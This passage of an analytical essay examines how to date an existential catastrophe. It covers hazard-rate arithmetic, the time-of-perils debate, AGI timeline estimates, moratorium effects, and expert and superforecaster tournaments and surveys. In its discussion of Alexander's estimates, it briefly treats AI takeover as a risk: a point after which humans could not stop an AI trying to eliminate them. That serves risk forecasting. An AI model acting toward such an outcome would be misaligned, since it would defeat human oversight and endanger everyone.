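|---|---|---|---|
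| 95% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 67% (Ord's dates) | 0.7% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

In the worked example, other new technologies and existing dangers add about one percentage point of risk. If x is 1.7%, that leaves about 0.6 points for AI. With Ord's dates, AI's chance of causing disaster then has to be below 1%. A forecaster who believes this but still puts the total risk at one in six has to place 15 points of risk after 2051, nearly all of it from sources other than AI.

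With Ord's dates and a 10% chance of disaster, the forecaster can justify putting the chance of disaster before 2051 at less than 8%. But for an 80% interval to start in 2051, the total risk has to be about 78%.

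## Justifying the latest date

A forecaster who can defend starting the window in 2051 needs a separate argument for ending it in 2101. People stop at 75 years for three reasons: they think the catastrophe will have happened or the danger will have passed by then, they think the dangerous technology will almost certainly have arrived, or they can't forecast any further ahead.

A forecaster's inability to see past a certain date is not evidence that the danger ends then. Someone with no idea what the 2110s will be like has no grounds for thinking them safer than the 2090s. They can still end the forecast in 2101, as long as they make clear that the danger may continue after that.

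The arrival of a technology closes the window only for a step risk, such as the creation of superintelligent AI. State risks, such as nuclear war, continue after the technology arrives, so their window can't close until the hazard falls.

### How far the hazard has to fall

Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year from 2051 to 2101, which gives a 9.5% risk over the fifty years. If the hazard stays at 0.2% for another thousand years, the chance of a catastrophe after 2101 is 78%, and the window holds only 11% of the combined risk. Even if the hazard fell tenfold in 2101, 63% of the combined risk would still come after the window.

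For the risk after the window to be at most a tenth of the combined total, it can't exceed about 1.06 percentage points. Humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving the window, so the later risk, given survival, can be at most 1.17%. Spread over a thousand years, that is a hazard of about 0.0012% a year, 170 times lower than during the window. If the hazard fell 200-fold, to 0.001% a year, the later risk would be about 9% of the total.

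The size of the drop depends on how far ahead the forecaster counts:

| Years counted after 2101 | Highest yearly hazard allowed | Drop needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.047% | 4-fold |
| 100 | 0.012% | 17-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.0012% | 170-fold |
| 10,000 | 0.00012% | 1,700-fold |

The thousand-year figure is a risk of 1 in 85,000 a year, almost the same as the 1 in 87,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated as a cautious upper limit on the annual risk of natural extinction. A civilisation with far more powerful technology than ours would therefore have to be about as safe as that limit implies our ancestors were.

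### The time of perils

The "time of perils" hypothesis predicts such a fall, with risk high for a limited period and then very low. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets inventing the means to destroy themselves. Some survive by setting limits on what they do, and the others perish. Ord calls our own dangerous period "the Precipice", and told Wiblin and colleagues that, like the Renaissance, it deserves a name.

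The period Ord describes is too long to support an end date of 2101. In the opening of *The Precipice*, he describes a test "over the next few centuries". If a risk of one in six per century lasted for three centuries from 2026, the total risk would be 42%, and 70% of that would fall after 2101.

Ord's argument that humanity can survive only a handful of such centuries also depends on the risk being high. At one in six per century, humanity has only a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. At 1% per century, the chance is 90%, and Ord accepts that the dangerous period could then last a very long time. In either case, the argument gives no reason to expect that humanity will lower the risk in time.

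In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long whatever people do this century, so preventing one catastrophe gains little. The claim therefore needs a short dangerous period followed by very low risk, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect that. In one of his examples, risk falls 200-fold, from 20% a century to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts twenty.

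Thorstad also points out that pessimists blame the present danger on powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise.

A dated forecast requires less than the view he attacks, because the forecaster can choose an end date. A forecast that counts risk only to the end of 2200 requires a 17-fold drop in risk that lasts one century, not millions of years.

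Readers of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of the argument, disagreed about whether a drop in risk would be surprising. One commenter argued that the recent rise is more surprising, and that anyone who accepts it should find a later fall no stranger than permanently high risk. A person's risk of death, for example, often jumps during an infection and then returns to normal. Another commenter replied that a steady upward trend or a rare sudden jump would leave the risk high, and the first conceded that they had overlooked some of the alternatives. An infected person's risk falls because the immune system clears the infection, so a forecaster needs to identify what would lower the risk from technology, and by when.

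### What could bring the risk down

Better institutions might lower the risk. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad tests this by imagining that a country with 5% of the world's people joins a world state. The new government would care about twenty times as many people, so it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. Even a forecast ending in 2200 needs a 17-fold drop in risk, which would require nearly all of that extra motivation to turn into extra safety.

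Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 per century, so removing them would cut his total risk estimate of one in six by only 0.06%. Settlements could provide much more safety if their risks were independent. If five settlements each had a 10% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all five would be 1 in 100,000. But AI and engineered pathogens could travel between nearby planets, so the risks wouldn't be independent. Distances of many light years might give people time to prepare, but Thorstad notes that humanity won't spread that far for many millennia.

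The most developed argument is the economic one behind the "Kuznets curve", in which the hazard rises and then falls. Aschenbrenner modelled a society that divides its workers between producing ordinary goods and producing safety. With C for consumption, H for the output of safety goods, and a, ε and β as constants:

> hazard rate = a × C^ε × H^(−β)

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move workers and scientists into safety work. Under favourable conditions, the hazard eventually falls exponentially towards zero. But Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research quickly becomes less productive.

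Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that consumption creates the danger, since engineered pathogens and AI come from advances in technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since largely answered that objection by making the hazard depend directly on the level of technology. In their model, faster progress can raise the hazard for a while and still lower the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level.

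The assumption that society chooses the best level of safety is harder to defend. Safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman makes a related criticism that is a serious problem for the forecaster: countries, however rich, may pay for dangerous technology because they fear their rivals.

The growth model is a decent reason to think the danger will end some day, but it also lowers the risk too slowly to show that the danger will end by 2101. If the hazard is 0.2% a year in 2101 and then declines at a steady rate, it has to halve about every four years to keep later risk to a tenth of the combined total. If it halves every 35 years, the time an economy growing at 2% a year takes to double, nearly half of the combined risk comes after 2101. Another commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic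 Growth* noticed that many of the original paper's graphs span hundreds of years.

Stable control of AI is the only one of these mechanisms that might work fast enough. In Gan's model, a company that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the danger from AI of a given capability every 2.9 months. At that rate, a 200-fold drop would take about 22 months. Gan fitted the rate to the AI Futures Project's judgements, not to measurements.

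Thorstad sets AI aside in a footnote as too large a subject for his paper. Matthew Rendall's reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, treats AI mainly as a step risk: either superintelligence is impossible or humanity gets one chance to survive its arrival. Rendall adds that a benign superintelligence would need a permanent advantage over all rivals to end the other dangers for good. He thinks it reasonable to assign a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and calls this his subjective judgement.

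A 5% or 10% chance that the hazard will drop may be enough to make the distant future worth protecting, but justifying a 2101 end date takes a much higher chance. Suppose the hazard either drops to zero in 2101 or stays at 0.2% a year for the next thousand years. To keep the risk after the window to a tenth of the combined risk during and after it, a forecaster has to be 98.6% sure of the drop. Even if they count only the risk up to the end of 2200, they have to be about 94% sure.

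Assuming that AI will end the danger also lowers the estimated risk within the window, as in the earlier worked example, because by Ord's dates, AI will probably arrive before the window opens in 2051.

### If AI takes longer

The curve through Ord's dates leaves a 13% chance that AI arrives after 2101 or never, so a forecaster would need to be more confident than Ord to justify ending the window in 2101 on the grounds that AI will almost certainly have arrived by then.

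In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave a 3–10% chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% over the following 45 years. His median was around 2075, with a long tail after it to allow for a collapse of civilisation, for AGI being extremely hard to build, and for a small chance that people agree not to build it for a long time.

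Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI probably needs several more major ideas about intelligence, some of which depend on earlier ones. Companies can buy more computing power, but extra researchers do little to speed up ideas that must come in sequence. He also rejects the argument that AGI must be close because nobody can see what is blocking it. Bridges stand up, he says, because engineers know how to build them, not because nothing is stopping them. When a language model does something impressive, he thinks we should conclude partly that the model is more intelligent than we thought, and partly that the task needed less intelligence than we assumed.

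Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the wait as a series of steps. Suppose AGI needs six ideas in a row, each taking a little over eight years on average, with the same chance of success every year. The chance of AGI is then 8% within 25 years, 80% between 25 and 75 years from now, and 12% later. This model produces the 25-to-75-year window, but only if the forecaster knows how many ideas are missing. If two, six and twelve are equally likely, the chance that AGI arrives within the window falls to 40%, with the rest split almost evenly between earlier and later. Benson-Tilsen writes that he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires. The speed-up that METR has since measured at Anthropic also makes his slow start less plausible.

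The writer Scott Alexander expects AGI sooner. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. He leaves the other 25% for later dates, mainly because he might be fundamentally wrong and because some smart people expect much slower progress. This kind of doubt has no natural end date, so it doesn't justify ending the window at 2101.

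Alexander also estimates the delay between AGI and the point at which humans could no longer stop an AI that tried to eliminate them. He gives a 50% chance that the delay is under 10 years and a 75% chance that it is under 50. If we draw curves through his figures, as we did for Ord's, and treat the arrival date and the delay as independent, the point of no return has roughly a 45% chance of coming before 2051, a 30% chance of coming inside the window, and a 25% chance of coming later or never. A long delay after AGI therefore helps to justify a later start but makes an end date of 2101 harder to defend.

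### What a pause does to the dates

A moratorium on AI has the same drawback. Suppose one begins in 2030, holds for thirty years and moves every later arrival in Ord's distribution back by the full thirty years. (This overstates the shift a little, because his dates already allow for some slowdown.)

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Before 2051 | 2051 to 2101 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
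| Ord's dates | 67% | 19% | 13% |
| With a 30-year moratorium | 15% | 63% | 21% |

Most arrivals now fall inside the window, but the chance of one after 2101 has also gone up, from 13% to 21%.

Whether the moratorium lowers the total risk depends on how people use the time. If AI would have a 10% chance of causing disaster without the delay and a 5% chance after it, the risk from AI falls to 5.8%. If researchers learn nothing, it stays at 10% and only the dates change. Other dangers also continue during the delay. If a safe superintelligence would otherwise have removed them, an extra thirty years at the rates in the earlier worked example (0.07% a year in total) would add about two percentage points of risk, which would cancel almost half of the reduction in AI risk.

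Bostrom considers a similar trade-off for people alive today, who may die of disease or old age while they wait. In his simplest model, the best delay is under 17 years in all but the most extreme cases. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Adding 17 years to Ord's median gives 2055, so a pause of that length would move many arrival dates into the early part of the window but few past 2101. Even a short pause may be difficult to get. Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks with China would produce a well-designed one if the United States decided to seek it today.

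If all technological progress stopped permanently, the window would have no latest date. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard would stay constant, so catastrophe would become certain in the long run. But that could take a very long time, because at Ord's rate of about 0.3% a century for existing dangers, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving another 23,000 years.

### Cutting off the tail

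Some forecasters assume that all the probability falls by 2101 because their chart ends there. Benson-Tilsen gives 10% by 2035 and a median of 2075, which fits a rise of one percentage point a year after 2035. If that rate continues to 2101, 26% of the probability falls before 2051, 50% falls inside the window, and the 24% that those forecasters leave out falls later or never.

If a forecaster deletes the probability after 2101 and rescales the rest to 100%, the median moves from 2075 to 2063, and the window's share rises from 50% to 66%. The year by which AGI is 90% likely moves from somewhere after 2101 to 2093. The forecast looks earlier and more precise, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. If the chart stops at 2080 instead, the median moves to 2052.

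## Using surveys and forecasting tournaments

Few people know enough about AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons to estimate every number in a forecast, so many use other people's estimates. To learn about timing from a survey, we need at least two cumulative probabilities from the same people, ideally for the years when the window opens and closes. Most surveys provide only one, or a date for the arrival of a technology rather than for a catastrophe.

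### The 2022 tournament

The main exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results Clancy and Sepulveda-Jimenez used. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. Williams, who summarised some of the results with the institute, counts 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields relevant to existential risk.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the tournament's four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged teams from the two groups. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning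 at every stage, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Neither is the same as an existential catastrophe.

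Hadshar, also writing with the institute, gives medians for three dates. The table's last column divides the 2050 figure by the 2100 figure to give the share of the risk through 2100 that falls before 2051.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Share before 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause: superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 43% |
| Extinction, any cause: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 30% |
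| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 34% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 42% |
| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 8% |
| AI extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 37% |

If the hazard were constant from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, about 36% of the risk would fall before 2051, because 28 of the 78 years do. Most of the shares in the table are close to 36%. The AI experts' medians for extinction imply almost exactly that share, although they imply that hardly any of the risk falls before 2031.

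The superforecasters' answers on AI extinction are very different, with 92% of the risk after 2050. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060, while the experts expected it in 2046, which probably explains part of the difference. The superforecasters' answers therefore give some support for opening the window in 2051, but only for someone who still expects advanced AI around 2060. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

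The table can't support an end date, because the questions stopped at 2100.

A survey after the tournament covered a longer period and asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two-thirds of the risk came after 2100. AI experts gave 6% and 7%, so only a seventh of their risk came after 2100. The experts' answers therefore support a window that closes around 2100, but this depends on how the question describes AI. When the question instead assumed AI that raises world output by more than 15% in a year, the experts gave 3% and 5%, which puts two-fifths of the risk after 2100. Only 23 experts answered, and the survey did not define extinction in any detail.

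### Asking for the year of extinction

The organisers also asked for the year in which humans will go extinct. Williams reports that the superforecasters' median was the year 15,000, with a 90% range from 2250 to 1,640,000. The experts' median was 6261, with a range from 2080 to 4,750,000. These forecasts don't support an 80% interval of 2051 to 2101 for human extinction, since both groups put most of the probability thousands of years later. Some participants used the doomsday argument to estimate how many people are still to be born, so some of these answers are not independent of the baselines discussed earlier.

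A separate sample of college graduates gave a median extinction year of 2500 and a median of 9 billion future births. These answers are inconsistent, because at the present rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion births would take 69 years. One reader suggested that people had imagined an extinction scenario or two and then guessed a year without thinking about probabilities. That would be the mistake of spreading all the probability over calendar years and leaving none for "never".

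### How wording changes the dates

The research group AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording on a much larger sample. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Half of them estimated the number of years until a milestone becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely (fixed-probability questions). The other half estimated the probability of the milestone within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 (fixed-year questions).

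If people had one stable set of beliefs, the two methods would produce roughly the same curve. For AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the fixed-probability group gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the fixed-year group gave the same chance within 34. Counting from 2023, those dates are 2040 and 2057. A 25-to-75-year window opens in 2051, so only the second date falls inside it. Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in earlier surveys. They don't know which method is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and got a combined date of 2047.

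Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made an even bigger difference. Researchers asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave even odds by 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be close. The occupation questions began with specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when they would be feasible. The whole 25-to-75-year window falls between the two dates, starting just after the earlier one.

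A forecaster who takes a date from a survey should therefore check for the other version of the question. If only one version exists, the 17-year gap is a reasonable minimum for the uncertainty that wording adds.

The answers also change quickly. The date for all tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the journal version of the 2023 results in October 2025. That month, AI Impacts said in its *FAQ* that results from a 2024 survey were coming soon.

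The wording of a question also affects the probabilities people give. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and showed examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. In the comments on the institute's announcement, an employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter pointed out that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter a great deal.

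An effect like this would not change the estimated timing if it divided every answer by the same number. If asking for odds cut both the 2050 and 2100 figures to a hundredth, the share of the risk before 2051 would stay the same. But people may adjust very small probabilities more than larger ones, and the very small ones are mostly for the early dates.

### Dates for a technology and dates for a catastrophe

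Several newer sources seem to offer dates for a catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety answered a survey about AGI and extinction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, reports on monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. Volunteers post forecasts on the website Metaculus. In 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chances of various disasters.

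| Source | What people estimated | What it dates |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 survey | Median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100; median year for even odds of AGI, 2033 | AGI, with only a total for the catastrophe |
| LEAP | AI's capabilities, adoption and effects on society | A technology and its effects |
| Metaculus, in 2025 | 0.3% chance of extinction before 2100 | Neither, with only a total for extinction |
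| Samotsvety | 10% chance that AI kills over a million people in some year of the next ten; 23% for war; 22% for a natural pandemic | Much smaller disasters, within ten years |

None of these shows how the risk of an existential catastrophe is distributed across the century. The February survey comes closest. Every respondent gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, before the window begins. To get from that to a date for the catastrophe, a forecaster still has to estimate how long after AGI it would happen and how likely it is.

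People who agree on how likely a technology is can still disagree widely about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. In a follow-up to the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI or very sceptical of the danger. The worried group gave an 88% chance that AI would surpass people in at least 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. But the worried group gave a 25% chance that AI would cause extinction by then, and the sceptics gave 0.1%.

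The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. They gave 40% and 30% for a broader set of bad outcomes, which included the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Karger concluded that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. This is probably right, but some of the increase in the sceptics' figure must come from counting milder disasters.

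Samotsvety's forecasts show how to use an estimate of when a technology will arrive in forecasting a disaster. One member gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives by then, and a 20% chance of that many deaths if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%, the highest of the group's answers for AI. This figure includes deaths in wars fought with AI, and even a war that kills a million people would leave humanity's potential almost entirely intact.

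LEAP's results need care for another reason. The *Introducing LEAP* post said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures. *A major flaw* (2025) pointed out that the panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, and the rest a slower one, would give the same answer as someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected its wording. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a more useful exercise, in which panellists updated an answer from LEAP's first survey in 2025.

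### Combining the answers

The method of combining survey answers can matter as much as the wording of the question. Six members of Samotsvety estimated the probability of a million deaths from AI at 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The median is 13% and the average is 17%. Samotsvety used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%. To calculate it, we convert each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiply the six odds together, take the sixth root, and convert the result back to a probability.

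This method gives low answers more influence, because a change from 2% to 1% counts about as much as one from 40% to 25%. One of the six wavered between 0.2% and 20% and joked about taking the geometric mean of their own opinions, which would be about 2%.

The choice of averaging method matters more when answers differ by larger factors. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100 into yearly risks. The geometric mean is 0.0136% a year, the median is 0.0287% and the ordinary average is 0.165%. If these rates lasted from 2023 to the end of 2100, the total risks would be 1.1%, 2.2% and 12.1%. The analysis leaves out five superforecasters who answered exactly zero, which raises the result slightly, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero.

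Medians are less sensitive to extreme answers than means are, but the medians for separate causes need not sum to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes total about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes. The difference could be risk from other sources or a result of adding medians.

Medians can also misrepresent timing. Suppose one person gives a 0% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and 10% by 2100, a second gives 4% and 5%, and a third gives 1% and 1%. The medians are 1% and 5%, so 20% of the risk up to 2100 seems to fall by 2050. But the three people's own shares are 0%, 80% and 100%. Averaging the probabilities for each date gives a share of 31%. This is the right figure for a conditional window if we trust all three equally, because a catastrophe would be evidence in favor of those who thought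 it more likely. The shares in the tournament table come from medians, so they are only a rough guide to what any participant thought.

The worst way to combine forecasts is to average the dates. If half of a group is sure that a catastrophe will come in the 2030s and the other half is sure of the 2090s, the average date is in the 2060s, near the middle of a 25-to-75-year window, even though nobody in the group expects a catastrophe then. Averaging their probability curves instead produces what statisticians call a mixture, which keeps both peaks. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's three answers and then averaged the curves.

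### Who answers, and what they gain from being right

The February 2026 survey's estimates of existential risk are probably high, and its AGI dates early, because of who took part. People who think existential risk is tiny rarely go to a summit about it, and people who expect AGI in 2090 have less reason to work on AI safety now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected AI to surpass people at all tasks 11 years earlier than the others did.

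The tournament had a similar problem, since experts who spent months arguing about extinction may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. According to a comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

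Rewarding people for accuracy, the usual way to encourage careful forecasts, doesn't work for extinction. A Metaculus user who says 0% will never lose points, because if humanity dies out nobody will be left to score the forecast. Even for disasters with survivors, people forecasting for 2100 would have to wait decades for their reward.

For questions about dates after 2030, the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. This lets the organisers reward participants soon and encourages participants to understand the other side's arguments. But it doesn't reward someone for being right when everyone else is wrong.

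The fifth of participants who did best at this task gave lower estimates. The best superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The median was 0.24% for the best AI experts, a group of only five people, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The timing was similar for both groups of experts, with 33% of the risk falling before 2051 for the best experts and 37% for all of them.

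A high reciprocal score may not be a good reason to trust someone's long-range forecasts more. Hadshar mentions evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy over short periods, but nobody knows whether they do over long ones. Superforecasters also did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, perhaps because they form a small social group and had often discussed forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts.

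Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to persuade each other. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs because they had little risk of being proved wrong soon. The participants who were most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. One participant partly blamed the format, because it is hard to resolve a complicated disagreement in written comments that others may answer a week later.

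### Can any of these numbers be trusted?

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They judged each method on its rigour, its treatment of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results were for policy. No method came out best. The doomsday argument did well on ease of use but scored "very low" on the other three criteria.

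Calculations based on data were not necessarily more objective than opinions. Two estimates of the risk that influenza research causes a global pandemic used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also found that researchers often repeat estimates from poorly applied methods when better ones exist. They recommended wider use of structured expert elicitation, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. The 2022 tournament was a large, careful exercise much like this, and the final estimates of its two main groups still differed widely.

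There is a good case that no aggregate forecast of total existential risk is reliable, since the groups' medians by 2100 run from 1% for superforecasters to 25% for the leaders surveyed in 2026, though the leaders were also asked about disempowerment. Using a private estimate instead doesn't solve the problem, because it has no better track record and fewer people have checked it.

The tournament's groups disagree more about the near future than the distant one. The AI experts' median probability of AI extinction was about 8 times the superforecasters' by 2100, 37 times by 2050, and 200 times by 2030. A group that exaggerated the risk tenfold at every date would still get the timing right, but these ratios change with the date, so the disagreement affects even a forecaster who only wants a conditional window. Anyone who uses these forecasts to date a catastrophe should give the share of the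 risk that falls within the window separately for each group, because an average would hide the disagreement about when the danger starts.

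## Correcting for the accuracy of long-range forecasts

We could choose between the superforecasters and the experts more easily if either group had a record of good forecasts over 25 or 75 years. Such records are rare because they require someone to check precise, written forecasts decades later. The few that exist suggest that a window of 25 to 75 years is too narrow for an 80% interval, and give a rough idea of how far to widen it.

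### A 25-year test

The best evidence comes from the same study in which Tetlock and colleagues asked about nuclear war. In 1988 and 1997 they asked people how likely each of 21 countries and groups was to openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The samples were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

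By 2022 the researchers could score every answer. They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. With f for the stated probability, and x equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

> Brier score = (f − x)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% earns a score of 0.25.

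| Questions and forecasters | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

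Over all three periods, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. In their 25-year forecasts, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that did not, although they spent only about a minute on each country. Experts on borders were no more accurate than other forecasters on that subject. Errors grew with time on both subjects, about two and a half times faster for borders.

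This is evidence of skill at 25 years, but it rests on few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The researchers also chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they accept that a sceptic could call these easy questions from a calm period.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear proliferation was easier to forecast because the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics of secession. If so, a forecaster should be more confident in dates for technologies whose requirements are known, such as mirror bacteria, than in dates for AI or the end of a moratorium.

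Nobody has scored forecasts like these at 75 years. A curve fitted to the scores suggests that border forecasts would become no better than a coin toss after just over 50 years, while the proliferation experts' forecasts would still be better than one after 100. But beating a coin toss is easy when events are rare. Someone who predicted that no country would change its nuclear status would have scored 0.12 over 25 years, less than half the coin-toss score.

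### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament tested forecasts on subjects closer to existential risk, but only over about three years. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

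| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Language models improved faster than expected, which explains most of each of the four results, so we should count them as a single surprise. That gives a ratio of about 3 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the four results to be independent. The 3 to 1 ratio is a moderate reason to prefer the experts' date for advanced AI, 2046, to the superforecasters' 2060, but it isn't evidence about whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe.

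Technology does not always arrive earlier than forecast. Both groups expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters thought machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts thought 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules had an advantage, since many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat continuing the trend.

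Participants' accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so we can't use their scores to choose between a 1% and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100.

### Old forecasts of new technology

Forecasts of when technologies will arrive have a longer record, which at first looks good. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources, mostly from the 1990s. One source was a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether anyone in the world had built and tested each system, and gave partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communication scored 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65.

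Kott and Perconti also describe a study by Fye and colleagues, which found that 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% of those over shorter periods.

Kott and Perconti counted a forecast for 2020 as correct if the technology existed by then, even if it had arrived in 2005. Fye and colleagues required the date to be right to within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so a forecast that something will happen in 50 years succeeds only if it happens in 35 to 65 years. A date window is also a forecast of when something will happen, so Fye and colleagues' 14% is more relevant to it than Kott and Perconti's 76%.

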